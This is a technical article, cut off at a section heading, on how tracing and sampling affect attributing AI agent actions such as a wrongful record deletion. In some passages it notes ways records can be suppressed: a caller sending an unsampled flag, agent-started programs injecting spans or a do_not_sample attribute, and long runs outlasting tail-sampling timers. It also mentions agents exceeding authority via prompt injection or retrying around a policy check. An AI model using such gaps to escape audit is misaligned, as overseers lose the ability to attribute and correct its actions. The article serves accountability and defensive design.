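# Sampled telemetry and complete audit records for AI agent accountability

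## What traces and audit records are, and what attribution needs from them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by choosing actions, such as searching a database, editing a file or sending a message, which other software carries out. Companies that operate agents usually record this activity with tracing, a technique engineers developed to find faults and delays in large software systems. Traces, logs and metrics are together called telemetry, the data a system emits so that engineers can see how it is working. An audit record, by contrast, is an entry that an organisation keeps as evidence of who did what, under a rule that every event of a defined kind must have an entry.

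A trace and an audit record can contain much of the same information about an action. But when a customer asks, weeks later, who deleted an account, many operators will have only tracing data. Whether they can answer from that data depends on what it contains, which runs it covers and how long they keep it.

### From an agent run to a trace

A run is everything that one agent instance (one running copy of an agent, with its own context) does on one task. Most of a run is a loop. The software sends the model the task and the history so far, and the model replies with either an answer or a request to use a tool. If the model requests a tool, the software executes it and adds the result to the history for the next model call. Some tools start another agent. This sub-agent receives its own task, goes through its own loop of model and tool calls, and returns a result that the parent agent reads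 much like a search result.

Tracing software records each of these operations, with its timing, as a span. *Traces*, part of the documentation for OpenTelemetry, a widely used open-source tracing standard, lists a span's main contents: a name, start and end times, its own identifier, its parent span's identifier, the trace's identifier, and attributes, which are labelled values such as a tool's name. All the spans with the same trace identifier make up a trace, and their parent identifiers arrange them in a tree. The root span is at the top and has no parent. Because each span carries these identifiers, a tracing backend can assemble the tree afterwards, even when the spans come from different processes, machines or data centres.

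Anthropic's *Observability with OpenTelemetry* describes how the Agent SDK, the company's toolkit for building agents, records traces. One span covers each turn, from the arrival of a prompt to the response, and each model request and tool call has its own span beneath it. A tool span has two children, one for the time spent waiting for permission and one for the execution. When the agent starts a sub-agent, the sub-agent's spans nest under the parent's tool span, so the whole delegation appears as one trace. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) describes similar trees of model-call and tool-execution spans exported by OpenHands and OpenClaw, two open-source agents. A trace does not always cover exactly one task. In Claude Code, the coding agent on which the SDK runs, each user prompt starts a new root span, according to Anthropic, so a long conversation can produce several traces connected only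 by a session identifier.

Here is an invented trace, shortened to eleven spans, from a company whose agents manage customer accounts. An employee has asked the parent agent to remove duplicate accounts and confirm by email. The operation names come from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, which still have "Development" status. In these conventions, "chat" means a model call. All the spans share one trace identifier.

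| Span | Parent | Operation | Agent instance | Start (s) | Duration (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | none | invoke_agent account_desk | parent | 0.0 | 24.0 |
| a2 | a1 | chat | parent | 0.1 | 3.4 |
| a3 | a1 | execute_tool delegate_task | parent | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| b1 | a3 | invoke_agent records_cleaner | sub-agent | 3.7 | 16.2 |
| b2 | b1 | chat | sub-agent | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| b3 | b1 | execute_tool find_duplicates | sub-agent | 7.9 | 1.2 |
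| b4 | b1 | chat | sub-agent | 9.2 | 5.1 |
| b5 | b1 | execute_tool delete_records | sub-agent | 14.4 | 0.8 |
| b6 | b1 | chat | sub-agent | 15.3 | 4.5 |
| a4 | a1 | chat | parent | 20.1 | 3.1 |
| a5 | a1 | execute_tool send_email | parent | 23.3 | 0.6 |

Span b5 records the deletion. Its parent is b1, which covers the sub-agent's whole run. The parent of b1 is a3, the tool call through which the parent agent delegated the work, and the parent of a3 is the root span. Together, these four spans show that a sub-agent called the deletion tool during a task that the parent agent had given it.

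They could not establish whose records the tool deleted, or what the employee had asked for. Those facts are in the payload, which is the full content of prompts, responses, tool inputs and tool results. The Agent SDK's telemetry leaves the payload out by default. According to Anthropic, its spans normally contain durations, model names and tool names, plus token counts if the model request returned them. An operator has to turn on the recording of prompts and tool content separately.

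### Two uses for the same data

The purpose of debugging is to find out why a kind of failure happens. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) surveys the upkeep of agent systems and divides it into monitoring, anomaly detection, root cause localization and resolution, all of which serve to keep the system working. It also calls root cause localization "failure attribution", meaning finding the step or component where a task went wrong. Accountability requires a different kind of attribution, which establishes which agent instance performed an action and on whose instruction. The action need not involve a fault, as with the deletion tool in the table, which worked correctly.

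In debugging, a trace from a fault-free run can help identify the fault in another run. For their benchmark in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) injected ten types of fault, such as an unavailable tool, a corrupted response or a bypassed guardrail, into five multi-agent applications and asked language models to name the type of fault from the trace. From a single trace, the strongest model tested put the right type first in only 24.8% of the faulty cases. Adding a second trace, from a fault-free run on the same input, raised one model's detection of context overflow, where an oversized response floods a model's context, by 55 percentage points.

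Much of debugging relies on this kind of comparison, and one example of a common fault is usually about as useful as another. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* accordingly states that 1% of traces or fewer can represent a high-volume system very accurately, though it advises against sampling where regulation prohibits dropping data.

Attribution means establishing who performed a particular action, so the investigator needs the record of that action. After a wrongful deletion, a thousand traces from other runs of the same agent might show how such deletions tend to happen, and might even point to the cause of this one, but they cannot show which instance made the deletion call.

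Traces and audit records differ more in what an operator guarantees about the data than in its format. Anthropic notes that once an operator attaches the end user's identity, the SDK's events about tool decisions and tool results become a per-user audit trail that security software can take in. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) sets a stricter standard. It defines audit as producing evidence for auditors, regulators and incident responders, and does not accept an ordinary log with a compliance tag. An exported event that names the user and the tool may contain everything an investigator wants, but it counts as an audit record only if the operator has committed to recording every such event and could tell if one were missing.

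### Accountability, auditability and auditing

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accountability, auditability and auditing, which are often confused. Accountability is the goal, reached when an auditor can tell whether the system followed its policies and, if it did not, who or what was responsible. A system is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to do that. Auditing is the process of using the available evidence to reconstruct behaviour, check it against policy and assign responsibility.

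Nian and colleagues give the example of a company's agent that looks up customer records, queries an outside service, and then writes and sends an email for a human operator. A day later, the recipient reports that the email contains information the company should not have disclosed. Auditing starts with that report, but whether the agent's actions can be audited depends on what the system recorded while the agent was running, because nobody can later capture a field that was never written down. Nian and colleagues conclude that an agent system must be auditable to be accountable. Being auditable does not make it accountable, since a company can hold excellent evidence and never look at it.

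The paper splits auditability into five dimensions, ranging from whether actions are recoverable to whether the evidence is intact, and leaves each deployment to set its own thresholds. It is a position paper, and its supporting measurements come from tools the researchers built themselves. They have not yet carried out a complete audit of a deployed system. The paper therefore offers limited evidence about how practical full auditability would be, but its definitions do not depend on that evidence.

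### A deletion that comes to light after 45 days

We assume that the company in the table has one million agent runs a day. Each run produces one trace of about 60 spans and 500 KB of content, and includes two consequential actions, meaning actions that change or disclose something outside the agent, such as a deletion, a payment or a sent message. That makes 60 million spans, 500 GB of content and two million consequential actions a day.

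The company and its figures are assumptions, but measurements by Zhang and colleagues give some support for the size of a run. The executions they recorded typically had from tens to a few hundred spans, and one they call representative had 64. Their median trace was about 108,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or roughly 430 KB at four characters a token. Their applications used three to five agents each, so a company with simpler agents would probably have smaller traces. The million runs and the two actions per run are just round numbers.

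On one of those days, a run deletes the records of a customer who is not a duplicate. Its trace looks like the one above, with no errors. The customer notices and complains 45 days later. During this interval, called the discovery delay here, the company starts about 45 million more runs. An investigator now has to find out what happened, which agent instance did it, on whose instruction, and who can be ruled out.

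To establish what happened, the investigator needs the time of the deletion, the tool, the records it was told to delete and the result, as well as the steps around the call. Nian and colleagues extend their email example to show why those steps matter. Suppose the agent first tried to send a different email, ran into a policy check, changed the content, tried again and got a human's approval. A log with only the database query and the final email doesn't let the investigator tell a clean run from a retry that worked around the policy, and the same problem arises with a deletion.

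Finding the instance is harder than finding the agent. OpenTelemetry's naming scheme has a field for the agent's unique identifier, but the example value, which begins with "asst_", looks like the identifier of a stored agent definition. If operators use the field that way, every copy of the account agent running that day would share one value, and the investigator would have to separate them by conversation or trace identifier. Sub-agents need identifiers as well. According to Last9's *Claude Code*, a monitoring vendor's guide, the model-request spans of a Claude Code sub-agent carry the sub-agent's identifier. They also carry the identifier of the agent that started it, unless the main agent did. In that case, the investigator has to work out the parent from the spans' position in the tree.

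The instruction behind an agent's action has usually passed through several parties. In another case from Nian and colleagues, agent A delegates a task to agent B, B uses a third-party skill, and the skill calls an outside service that returns sensitive data. The log records B's call but nothing about A, so it shows the immediate executor but can't be used to trace responsibility back to A. Tallam finds that existing authorisation software has a similar problem, as it tends to keep only the most recent caller in a chain of human, planner, executor and tool. By default, the identity attributes in the Agent SDK record the credential of the service that runs the agent, not the person who made the request. That person appears only if the operator adds their identity to each call, as Anthropic recommends for applications with many users. In the channel sessions of Claude Tag, where people summon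 Claude by tagging it, the agent works under an identity shared by the whole organisation, and Anthropic warns against relying on the user attributes to identify who tagged it.

An agent may also do something that no human told it to do. Wang and colleagues note that prompt injection and malicious tool outputs, among other things, can cause an agent to exceed its authority. If the sub-agent deleted the records because of a sentence in a document it had read, the employee's request would look innocent, and only the payload of the earlier steps would reveal the cause.

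A trace identifier links records but does not prove who produced them. Claude Code, for example, passes the current trace context to the shell commands it runs, and Anthropic notes that any subprocess that reads that context can place its own spans under the same trace.

One trustworthy entry naming the instance that made the deletion call clears every other instance. If the entry is missing, the investigator cannot clear an instance just because no deletion is recorded against it, since it may have acted without leaving a record. Nian and colleagues note a similar ambiguity in the phases of a run, where their coverage measure cannot by itself separate a phase that did not occur from one that occurred without a record. They leave this as an open problem. At the example company, a gap of 1% in the record of consequential actions would mean 20,000 actions a day with no entry. Any instance that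 was running at the time and had permission to delete customer records could have taken one of those actions.

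## How head sampling decides before the agent has acted

Many gaps in tracing data are deliberate. Operators can limit the volume of data by keeping only a fraction of their traces. The selection method that uses the fewest resources is head sampling, in which the software decides whether to keep a trace when the trace starts. It keeps each trace with probability p, the sampling rate. In the example trace, the software decides at 0.0 seconds, before any model has proposed deleting anything. The sub-agent calls the deletion tool at 14.4 seconds, after three model calls.

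### From trace identifier to sampled flag

OpenTelemetry's *Tracing SDK*, the specification for the library that runs inside a traced program, sets the order of steps for starting a span. The library takes the trace identifier from the parent span or, if there is no parent, generates a new one. It then calls the sampler, the component that decides whether to drop the span, before generating the span's own identifier and creating the span according to that decision. If the sampler drops the span, the library discards any data the program later attaches to it and exports nothing. The span still gets an identifier so that ordinary logs can refer to it. An investigator may therefore find an identifier in an application log but no matching trace.

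The sampler receives the trace identifier, the parent's context, and the new span's name, type, links and initial attributes. For the root span of an agent run, these can identify the agent but not the tools it will call.

OpenTelemetry's *TraceState* sets out the current method of probability sampling, which still has "Development" status. It compares two numbers. The first is a randomness value R, normally the last 14 hexadecimal (base-16) digits of the trace identifier, which amount to 56 random bits. The other is a rejection threshold T, which follows from the sampling rate:

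T = (1 − p) × 2^56

The sampler keeps the span if R ≥ T, where T is the threshold. At a sampling rate of 100%, T is zero and the sampler keeps every span. At 1%, T begins with the hexadecimal digits fd70a4, close to the top of the range, and about one identifier in a hundred reaches it.

A sampler can decide whether to keep a trace from the trace's identifier and the sampling rate, without using any information about the run itself. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), the web standard for passing trace information between services, uses the identifier 4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736 in its examples. The identifier's last 14 digits, ce929d0e0e4736, lie about 80.7% of the way up the range. A sampler set to 25% would keep this trace because it keeps the top quarter of the range, which starts at c0. Samplers set to 10% or 1% would drop it.

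The outcome travels to other services as one bit, the sampled flag. In the W3C format it sits at the end of a header that accompanies each request:

`00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

The header's four parts are the format version, the trace identifier, the caller's span identifier and the flags, where 01 means sampled and 00 means not sampled. Each service that continues the trace replaces the caller's span identifier with its own and sends the header with its requests.

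W3C treats the flag as a recommendation, so setting it doesn't guarantee that anyone records the trace. A service may disregard the flag because it doesn't trust the caller, the caller has a bug, or it can't handle the load. The standard also warns that an attacker could set the flag on every request and overwhelm a service with tracing work. For accountability, it is probably worse if a caller sends 00, because that can suppress the record in every later service that follows the flag. A program started by an agent can do the same if it can write the header on its own requests.

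### Ratio-based and parent-based samplers

OpenTelemetry's original ratio-based sampler, TraceIdRatioBased, also bases its decision on the trace identifier, but the specification never fixed the algorithm, so libraries in different programming languages could decide differently about the same trace. OpenTelemetry therefore recommends this sampler only for root spans. It has deprecated the sampler in favour of one that uses the threshold above, but libraries may not remove the old sampler or change its behaviour before 1 January 2027.

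A parent-based sampler applies a sampling ratio only to root spans. For any other span, it copies the parent's decision by default. *Sampling Strategies*, in the documentation for the open-source search and analytics system OpenSearch, recommends this approach for most deployments because it prevents traces in which some services recorded a request and others did not.

A sub-agent inherits the sampling decision made for its parent. In the example, the sampler decides once, for span a1, and the other ten spans follow. The investigator therefore gets either a trace of the whole delegation, from the employee's request to the deletion, or no trace at all. Keeping or dropping the trace as a whole makes sense because a partial one is less useful. *The Benefit of Hindsight* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2022) points out that a partial trace has limited value in diagnosis, and much the same is true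 for an investigator who needs the chain of instructions.

Head sampling can also defeat an operator's attempt to get better records of a risky sub-agent. AWS's *Configuring sampling rules*, from the documentation for its tracing service X-Ray, warns that a rule written for one service has no effect if another service always calls it, because the sampling decision arrives with the request. A rule to keep every run of the records-cleaning sub-agent would therefore do nothing if the account agent always starts it. The operator would have to raise the sampling rate for the account agent instead, and pay for traces of all its other work.

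OpenTelemetry's parent-based sampler lets an operator override the default and record spans whose parent was not sampled. The operator would then have a record of the deletion but not of the request that led to it.

### Four agents in a chain

Suppose agent A delegates to B, B to C, and C to D, each in its own service, and D makes the deletion. An investigator needs the spans from all four to trace responsibility back to the original request.

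If each service samples independently at p = 0.1, the full chain survives with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001. D's spans survive 10% of the time, but only one in a thousand of the deletions they record has the complete chain above it.

Consistent probability sampling avoids this multiplication. Every service compares its own threshold with the same R, so a trace that passes at a low rate also passes at every higher rate. OpenTelemetry gives the example of a frontend sampled at 100%, a storage service at 10% and a cache at 0.1%. One trace in ten then contains the frontend and storage spans, and one in a thousand is complete. In general, the fraction of traces that are complete equals the lowest sampling rate among the services in the chain.

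| How the services decide | Full chain survives if all four use 10% | Full chain survives if A uses 100%, B and C 10%, and D 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Parent-based | 10% | 100% |
| Consistent probability | 10% | 1% |
| Independent | 0.01% | 0.01% |

With parent-based sampling, the rates set for B, C and D never apply. Consistent sampling lets each service's owner limit that service's volume, but a low rate at D removes the spans that record the deletion.

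A sampling scheme that works well within one trace doesn't help when a task spans several, as it can in Claude Code, which creates a separate trace for each prompt. If a user gives an instruction in one prompt and the agent acts on it during a later one, a 10% sampler that decides on each trace separately keeps both only 1% of the time. OpenTelemetry's new design lets a program supply its own randomness value and reuse it for several root spans, so that they are kept or dropped together. An agent framework would have to do this deliberately, for example by assigning one value to each session.

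### Where low sampling rates come from

*Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes the Google system that established this way of sampling. Its first production version kept an average of one trace in 1,024, mainly to limit the slowdown from tracing. On a web search cluster, tracing every request raised average latency by 16.3% and cut throughput by about 1.5%. Tracing one request in 16 raised latency by 2.1%, which was within the experimental error, and tracing one in 1,024 caused no measurable slowdown.

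A second round of sampling limited how much data reached central storage. The collection system hashed each span's trace identifier to a number between 0 and 1 and kept the span if the number fell below a set value. All the spans in a trace share an identifier, so the system kept or discarded whole traces, even when their spans came from thousands of machines.

Speed is a much weaker reason to sample when tracing agents. Creating a span took Dapper roughly 200 nanoseconds, so the 60 spans of a run at the example company would need about 11 microseconds on the same hardware. Writing them to disk would take more time, but the run in the table lasts 24 seconds, most of it spent waiting for a model.

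Volume is a better argument for head sampling. Dapper's spans averaged 426 bytes and left out payloads by default. At the example company, 500 KB of content across 60 spans comes to about 8 KB a span, roughly 20 times as much. Sampling at 1% would reduce the daily volume from 500 GB to 5 GB. The dropped spans also use no network capacity and need no backend processing. OpenTelemetry also describes head sampling as easy to understand and configure.

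By the usual rules of thumb, though, the company wouldn't sample at all, because a million runs a day is only about 12 a second. Sigelman and colleagues thought services with dozens of requests a second could handle tracing every one, and OpenTelemetry suggests considering sampling from about 1,000 traces a second. OpenSearch recommends keeping everything below 100 requests a second, 10% between 100 and 1,000, and 5% above that, where it also recommends sampling by outcome. But these guidelines are for ordinary services, and an agent's traces can be far larger.

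Current defaults vary, but OpenTelemetry's libraries keep every trace unless the operator configures them otherwise. Several tools for tracing language-model applications do the same, including Langfuse, LangSmith (according to LangChain's *Set a sampling rate for traces*) and the product described in Confident AI's *Trace Sampling*. MLflow's *Sampling Strategies for Distributed Systems Observability* advises against sampling agent runs, because the same prompt rarely produces the same output twice and the trace may be the only record of why an agent acted. The article also promotes MLflow's own full tracing of agents, but its point about repeatability is sound.

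By default, the X-Ray library records the first request each second and 5% of the rest. If the example company's runs arrived evenly and all its servers shared the one-per-second allowance, X-Ray would keep about 132,000 of the million runs a day, or 13%. Raising the rate to 100% would not turn the traces into an audit record. AWS advises against it because traces are not intended for auditing or forensic analysis, and full sampling can create a false expectation that X-Ray never loses a trace.

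Much lower rates appear in the research literature. Zhang, Xie and colleagues reported a default rate of 0.1% in Jaeger, an open-source tracing system, and a rate of 0.001% in some production systems, citing papers on tracing at Google and Facebook. These figures date from 2022 or earlier and reflect what engineers found adequate for very busy web services, so they are not evidence of how operators sample agents now.

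### The chance of keeping one harmful run

At p = 0.01, the wrongful deletion at the example company has a 1% chance of being recorded in a trace. In the other 99% of cases, head sampling excludes the trace before the agent does anything, so the evidence is missing whether the customer complains after an hour or after 45 days.

Sampling is more likely to capture a harm that happens repeatedly. If each harmful run is a separate trace with its own random identifier, the probability of keeping at least one of n such runs is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the sampling rate. At a 1% rate, this probability first exceeds one half at 69 runs.

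| Sampling rate | Harmful runs needed for an even chance of keeping at least one | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 29 |
| 5% | 14 | 59 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |

Sigelman and colleagues defended low sampling rates by arguing that in a high-volume service, any notable pattern that occurs once will occur thousands of times. At one trace in 1,024, a pattern that occurs 3,000 times has about a 95% chance of leaving at least one trace, which is enough for an engineer who wants to see what the pattern looks like. They acknowledged that low rates can miss important events in quieter services.

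When many runs make the same error, a sampled trace identifies only the run it recorded. If 69 agent instances each delete a different customer's records by mistake and the sampler keeps one of the traces, the other 68 customers cannot learn from it which run deleted theirs.

An operator can raise the chance of keeping some kinds of run by using information available at the start. One configuration in OpenTelemetry's specification keeps every trace that begins at a checkout, none that begin with a health check and 10% of the others. The example company could keep every run of agents that have permission to delete records and sample the rest at 1%. This works as long as the company can recognise the dangerous runs in advance. It would save nothing if the company wanted to keep every run that might take a consequential action, since all its runs fit that description.

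### Estimating totals

Suppose that 10,000 of the company's runs on one day each delete one record. A 1% sample would contain about 100 of those deletions, and dividing the sampled count by p gives an estimate of the total. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many repetitions. Its standard deviation is

√(N(1 − p) / p) = √(10,000 × 0.99 / 0.01) ≈ 995

About 95% of the time, the estimate would fall between roughly 8,000 and 12,000. That is good enough for a manager who wants to know whether deletions have doubled since last month, and it takes a hundredth of the volume.

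The relative error shrinks as the total grows. The standard deviation is about 1% of the total for a million events, 10% for 10,000, and 100% for 100. For a single deletion, the same formula gives an estimate of 100 deletions if the sampler keeps the trace and zero if it doesn't. The estimate is unbiased because its average over many repetitions is exactly one, but it is useless for finding out about that deletion.

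The calculation also assumes that each event belongs to a different trace. If the 10,000 deletions came in pairs from 5,000 runs, the sampler would keep or lose both members of each pair, and the standard deviation would rise to about 1,400. Coehlo, Merchant and Stokely (2012), in *Uncertainty in Aggregate Metrics from Sampled Distributed Traces*, worked out how to account for such dependence in Dapper's data. In one of their examples, estimated disk accesses jumped about 65-fold in a day for one data partition and about 300-fold for another, but only the 65-fold increase was statistically significant and lasted beyond the initial spike. A large estimated increase can come from very few sampled records, each with a large weight.

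To weight traces correctly, an analyst needs to know the probability that the sampler kept each one. OpenTelemetry's new samplers write the rejection threshold into the trace context for this purpose, so a span with the value fd70a4 counts as about 100 spans. According to Elastic's *How we fixed head-based sampling in OpenTelemetry*, the Java library already records the threshold for sampled root spans. X-Ray's default is harder to correct for because it always keeps the first run in each second and gives every other run a 5% chance.

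Complete traces matter less for estimating totals than for attribution. *Estimation from Partially Sampled Distributed Traces* (2021) presents an unbiased estimation method for traces that are missing some spans because each span had its own independent sampling rate. In many cases, this method gives a smaller error than using complete traces alone. The incomplete traces would often be of little use to someone trying to follow an instruction from one agent to the next.

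Another advantage of ratio-based head sampling is that it selects runs at random, regardless of how they turn out. A wrongful deletion that completes without an error is therefore as likely to leave a trace as a run that crashes. Sampling by outcome catches more of the runs that look faulty, but it no longer gives both kinds of run an equal chance of being traced.

### Why a missing trace cannot clear a suspect

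Suppose 100 agent instances could have made the deletion, exactly one did, and nothing yet distinguishes them, so each has a 1% probability of being responsible. The company samples 1% of its traces, and a search of the sampled traces finds no deletion by instance 37.

If instance 37 is responsible, the search would still come up empty 99% of the time, because the sampler would usually have dropped the trace. If it is not responsible, the search is certain to come up empty. By Bayes' rule, the probability that instance 37 made the deletion is now

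(0.01 × 0.99) / (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 0.0099

It has fallen from 1% to 0.99%. The result depends heavily on the sampling rate:

| Sampling rate | Probability that instance 37 is responsible, after a search finds no deletion by it |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99% |
| 10% | 0.90% |
| 50% | 0.50% |
| 90% | 0.10% |
| 99% | 0.01% |
| 100% | 0 |

These figures assume that every trace the sampler keeps is complete and correctly identifies the instance. Losing or deleting traces after sampling would weaken the evidence further.

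Even the small drop at 1% comes entirely from the possibility that the sampler kept instance 37's trace and the trace shows no deletion. If the investigator finds no trace of that run, the probability goes back to exactly 1%. The sampler was equally likely to drop the run whether or not it included the deletion, so the missing trace is not evidence of what the agent did either way.

If the sampler kept instance 37's run and the complete trace contains no deletion, the investigator can rule out that instance, and the probability for each of the other 99 rises to 1.01%. But at a 1% sampling rate, the sampler keeps on average one trace from the 100 candidates, and there is a 37% chance that it keeps none.

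## How tail sampling decides after the run, and which harmful runs it discards

Unlike head sampling, tail sampling postpones the decision until most or all of a trace's spans have reached a central point, so an operator can choose traces by what happened in them. For example, OpenTelemetry suggests keeping every trace that contains an error, or keeping more traces from a newly deployed service. It considers tail sampling almost always necessary for larger systems that have to sample. Tail sampling helps with attribution only if the harmful run looks different from other runs when the decision is made.

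### From the first span to the decision

OpenTelemetry's tail sampling processor is a component of the Collector, a program that receives telemetry from applications, processes it and forwards it to storage. The processor's manual, pkg.go.dev's *Tail Sampling Processor* (2026), lists it as still in beta. Applications send it each span, the record of one operation, when that operation ends. The processor groups the spans by trace identifier and holds them in memory. The first span to arrive for a trace starts a timer. When the timer runs out, the processor checks the spans received so far for that trace against the operator's rules, called policies. If a "drop" policy matches, the processor discards the trace, regardless of the other policies. Otherwise it keeps the trace only if at least one policy selects it.

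By default, the wait is 30 seconds and the buffer holds 50,000 traces. Grafana's *otelcol.processor.tail_sampling*, the documentation for a product built around a later version of the same component, gives the same figures. In the example run, the first span to finish is the parent agent's first model call, at 3.5 seconds. Ignoring transmission delays, the processor decides 30 seconds later, at 33.5 seconds. The run ends at 24 seconds, so all eleven spans arrive before the decision.

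If the buffer is full when a new trace arrives, the processor removes the oldest trace, even if its timer is still running. The example company starts about 12 runs a second, so only about 350 traces, with some 175 MB of content, are waiting at any time. The default buffer would start losing undecided traces at roughly 1,700 new traces a second.

All the spans of a trace must go to the same collector. If the parent agent's spans went to one collector and the sub-agent's to another, each collector would decide separately whether to keep its part, and the company might keep the record of the deletion but lose the record of the request that led to it. The pkg.go.dev manual therefore recommends two layers of collectors, the first of which only routes spans, sending all those from one trace to the same collector in the second.

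Spans that arrive after the decision inherit it as long as the trace still has an entry in the buffer. Once newer traces have pushed that entry out, the processor treats the next late span as the start of a new trace, waits another 30 seconds and decides again. An operator can add caches that keep decisions for longer, but their default size is zero.

### Testing the policies on the wrongful deletion

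Suppose the company sets up five policies:

| Policy | Setting | Does it select the wrongful deletion? |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Any span has an error status | No, every operation succeeded |
| Latency | The trace is longer than 30 seconds | No, the run took 24 seconds |
| Attribute | The tool `delete_records` ran | Yes |
| Rate limit | Up to 1 MB of traces a second | Only if capacity remains, about 18% of the time |
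| Random remainder | 1% of all traces | 1% of the time |

The sub-agent had permission to delete records, so the tool accepted the call, took 0.8 seconds and returned success, as it would have for a real duplicate. A latency threshold of 20 seconds would catch the run but also most other account clean-ups.

The rate limit admits traces regardless of their content. It can also exclude large runs, because the manual's byte limit has a burst capacity, the most data it can admit at once, and a trace bigger than that can never pass.

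The attribute policy is by far the best of the five for attribution. If 10,000 runs a day delete a record, keeping all of them takes 5 GB a day, the same volume as a 1% head sample of all runs. The company would then have a trace of every deletion instead of one in a hundred.

But someone has to name the deletion tool in the policy beforehand. If a developer later adds a tool called `merge_accounts`, which deletes one of the two accounts it merges, the policy doesn't mention it, so the sampler keeps its traces only through the rate limit or the random remainder. It is harder to write a policy for a general-purpose tool, such as one that runs shell commands. The tool's name is the same whether the command lists files or deletes them, and the command is part of the payload, which many operators don't record.

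An operator can reverse the rule and keep every trace that includes a tool not on a list of harmless ones. Traces that include a new tool are kept until someone adds the tool to that list. This is safer, but every run at the example company takes two consequential actions, so the reversed rule would keep everything. The manual also describes an attribute, `app.force_sample`, that makes the sampler keep any trace containing it. The developers of a dangerous tool could set it without waiting for the team that runs the collectors to update a list.

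The same configuration has an opposite attribute, `app.do_not_sample`. Because a drop policy overrides all the others, one span with this attribute would remove the whole trace, including the record of the deletion. A program that an agent starts can sometimes add spans to the agent's trace, as Anthropic warns for Claude Code. An operator who wants to use traces as evidence should probably not let applications set such an attribute.

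A policy that names the tool also lets an investigator infer more from a missing trace. Suppose that, for the 100 suspects in the head-sampling example, the policy captures 99% of runs that delete something and the sampler keeps a random 1% of the rest. If instance 37 has no trace, the probability that it made the deletion falls from 1% to about 0.01%. Under head sampling, it would have stayed at 1%.

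This inference depends on the 99% figure being accurate, which the operator has to establish. OpenTelemetry's *Tail Sampling Processor* lists counters for traces that left the buffer too early or exceeded a size limit, and a measure of how late delayed spans arrived. These metrics show the size of some of the gaps but don't identify the affected runs. Estimating totals from the surviving traces is also harder than with head sampling, because a trace selected by the deletion policy represents one run, while a trace from the 1% sample of the remaining runs represents a hundred. OpenTelemetry can label each kept trace with the policy that selected it, but this feature is in alpha and off by default.

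### Runs that outlast the timer

A 30-second wait is more than enough for a web request but can be much too short for an agent run. When it is too short, the deletion policy fails in a way its author may not expect.

Suppose the deletion in the example needs a person's approval, and the person takes a minute to give it. When the timer runs out at 33.5 seconds, the processor has four finished spans: three model calls and a search for duplicates. It discards the trace unless the rate limit or the random remainder selects it. The deletion span arrives about 40 seconds later, and the processor applies the same decision to it without applying the policy that names the deletion tool. Actions risky enough to need approval may therefore be more likely to go missing than routine ones.

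At 12 new traces a second, an entry stays in the default buffer for about 72 minutes, so the inherited decision lasts that long and the processor discards everything the run sends in that time. The next span then starts a new 30-second wait. In a run of several hours, the deletion policy would apply for only about 30 seconds in every 72 minutes. If the deletion fell within those 30 seconds, the company would keep the record of it, but the spans from the start of the run would already be gone. Adding a cache for "drop" decisions would make the original decision last even longer.

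Amy's *Observability for long-running agent runs*, an engineering note from a small vendor, describes runs of that length, with 200 tool calls over eight hours, including retries and human approvals. Langfuse (2024) reports that teams with long-lived agents have traces containing up to hundreds of thousands of recorded operations.

Latency policies can also miss these runs. The processor measures a trace's duration from the earliest start to the latest end among the spans that have arrived. With the default wait, a policy for runs longer than ten minutes would miss nearly all of them, because most of their spans don't exist yet when the processor measures the duration.

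A longer wait would help, but with an eight-hour timer the example company would have about 333,000 traces waiting at once, with 167 GB of content. A second timer, which is off by default, can reduce the amount of content held in memory. It starts when the root span arrives, which is normally last. If the company set the main timer to eight hours and the second to ten seconds, short runs would get a decision soon after they ended, and only unfinished runs would keep their full content in memory. The buffer would still need room for 333,000 entries, most of them nearly empty.

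Amy instead gives each phase of a job its own trace, connects the phases with a shared identifier, and writes anything it might need to replay to an append-only record. The traces serve mainly as an index to that record. Per-phase traces fit the timer better, but a tail sampler would decide on each phase separately, so it could keep the phase with the deletion and drop the phase in which the user gave the instruction.

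Some multi-agent systems accidentally split one request across several traces. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (Siddharth, Garai et al., 2026) describes an IBM system in which each agent writes its own log and doesn't pass its trace context to the next agent. An engineer has to join the logs to follow a request. A sampler that groups spans by trace identifier would treat the request as several unrelated traces, and a policy that matched the last agent's action wouldn't make the sampler keep the traces of the agents that had delegated that action.

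### What it costs to collect every trace first

Tail sampling reduces storage, but applications still have to record and send every span. In 2022, Zhang, Xie and colleagues compared OpenTelemetry's tail sampling with Hindsight, their own system, which collects a trace only after detecting a problem. In a test with two services that did no other work, tail sampling cut peak throughput from about 71,000 requests a second to 41,400, a loss of 42%. Even at that lower rate, the collector couldn't keep up, and 94% of the trace data was lost.

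That test was designed to make the overhead visible. On a simulated system of 93 services, modelled on traces from the Chinese company Alibaba, tail sampling reduced peak throughput by 14%. When the applications had to wait for the collector to accept each span, the loss was again 42%. Zhang, Xie and colleagues also report network traffic of up to 200 MB a second from each node, and note that tail sampling needs 100 times the collector capacity of 1% head sampling. The last figure is simple arithmetic that assumes collectors scale perfectly.

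These costs matter much less at the example company, which produces only about 700 spans and 5.8 MB a second in total. Zhang, Xie and colleagues mention a commercial product whose limit at the time was just under 6 MB a second per collector, so a handful of machines would probably be enough. A company with thousands of times as many runs could need far more machines. OpenTelemetry warns that tail sampling can require dozens or even hundreds.

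Very large systems sometimes put a head sampler in front of the tail sampler to reduce the load. This removes most of the tail sampler's benefit for attribution. If the head sampler keeps 10% of traces, a tail sampling policy that selects every trace containing a deletion can only select from that 10%.

### How Gleaner and UniSage choose traces

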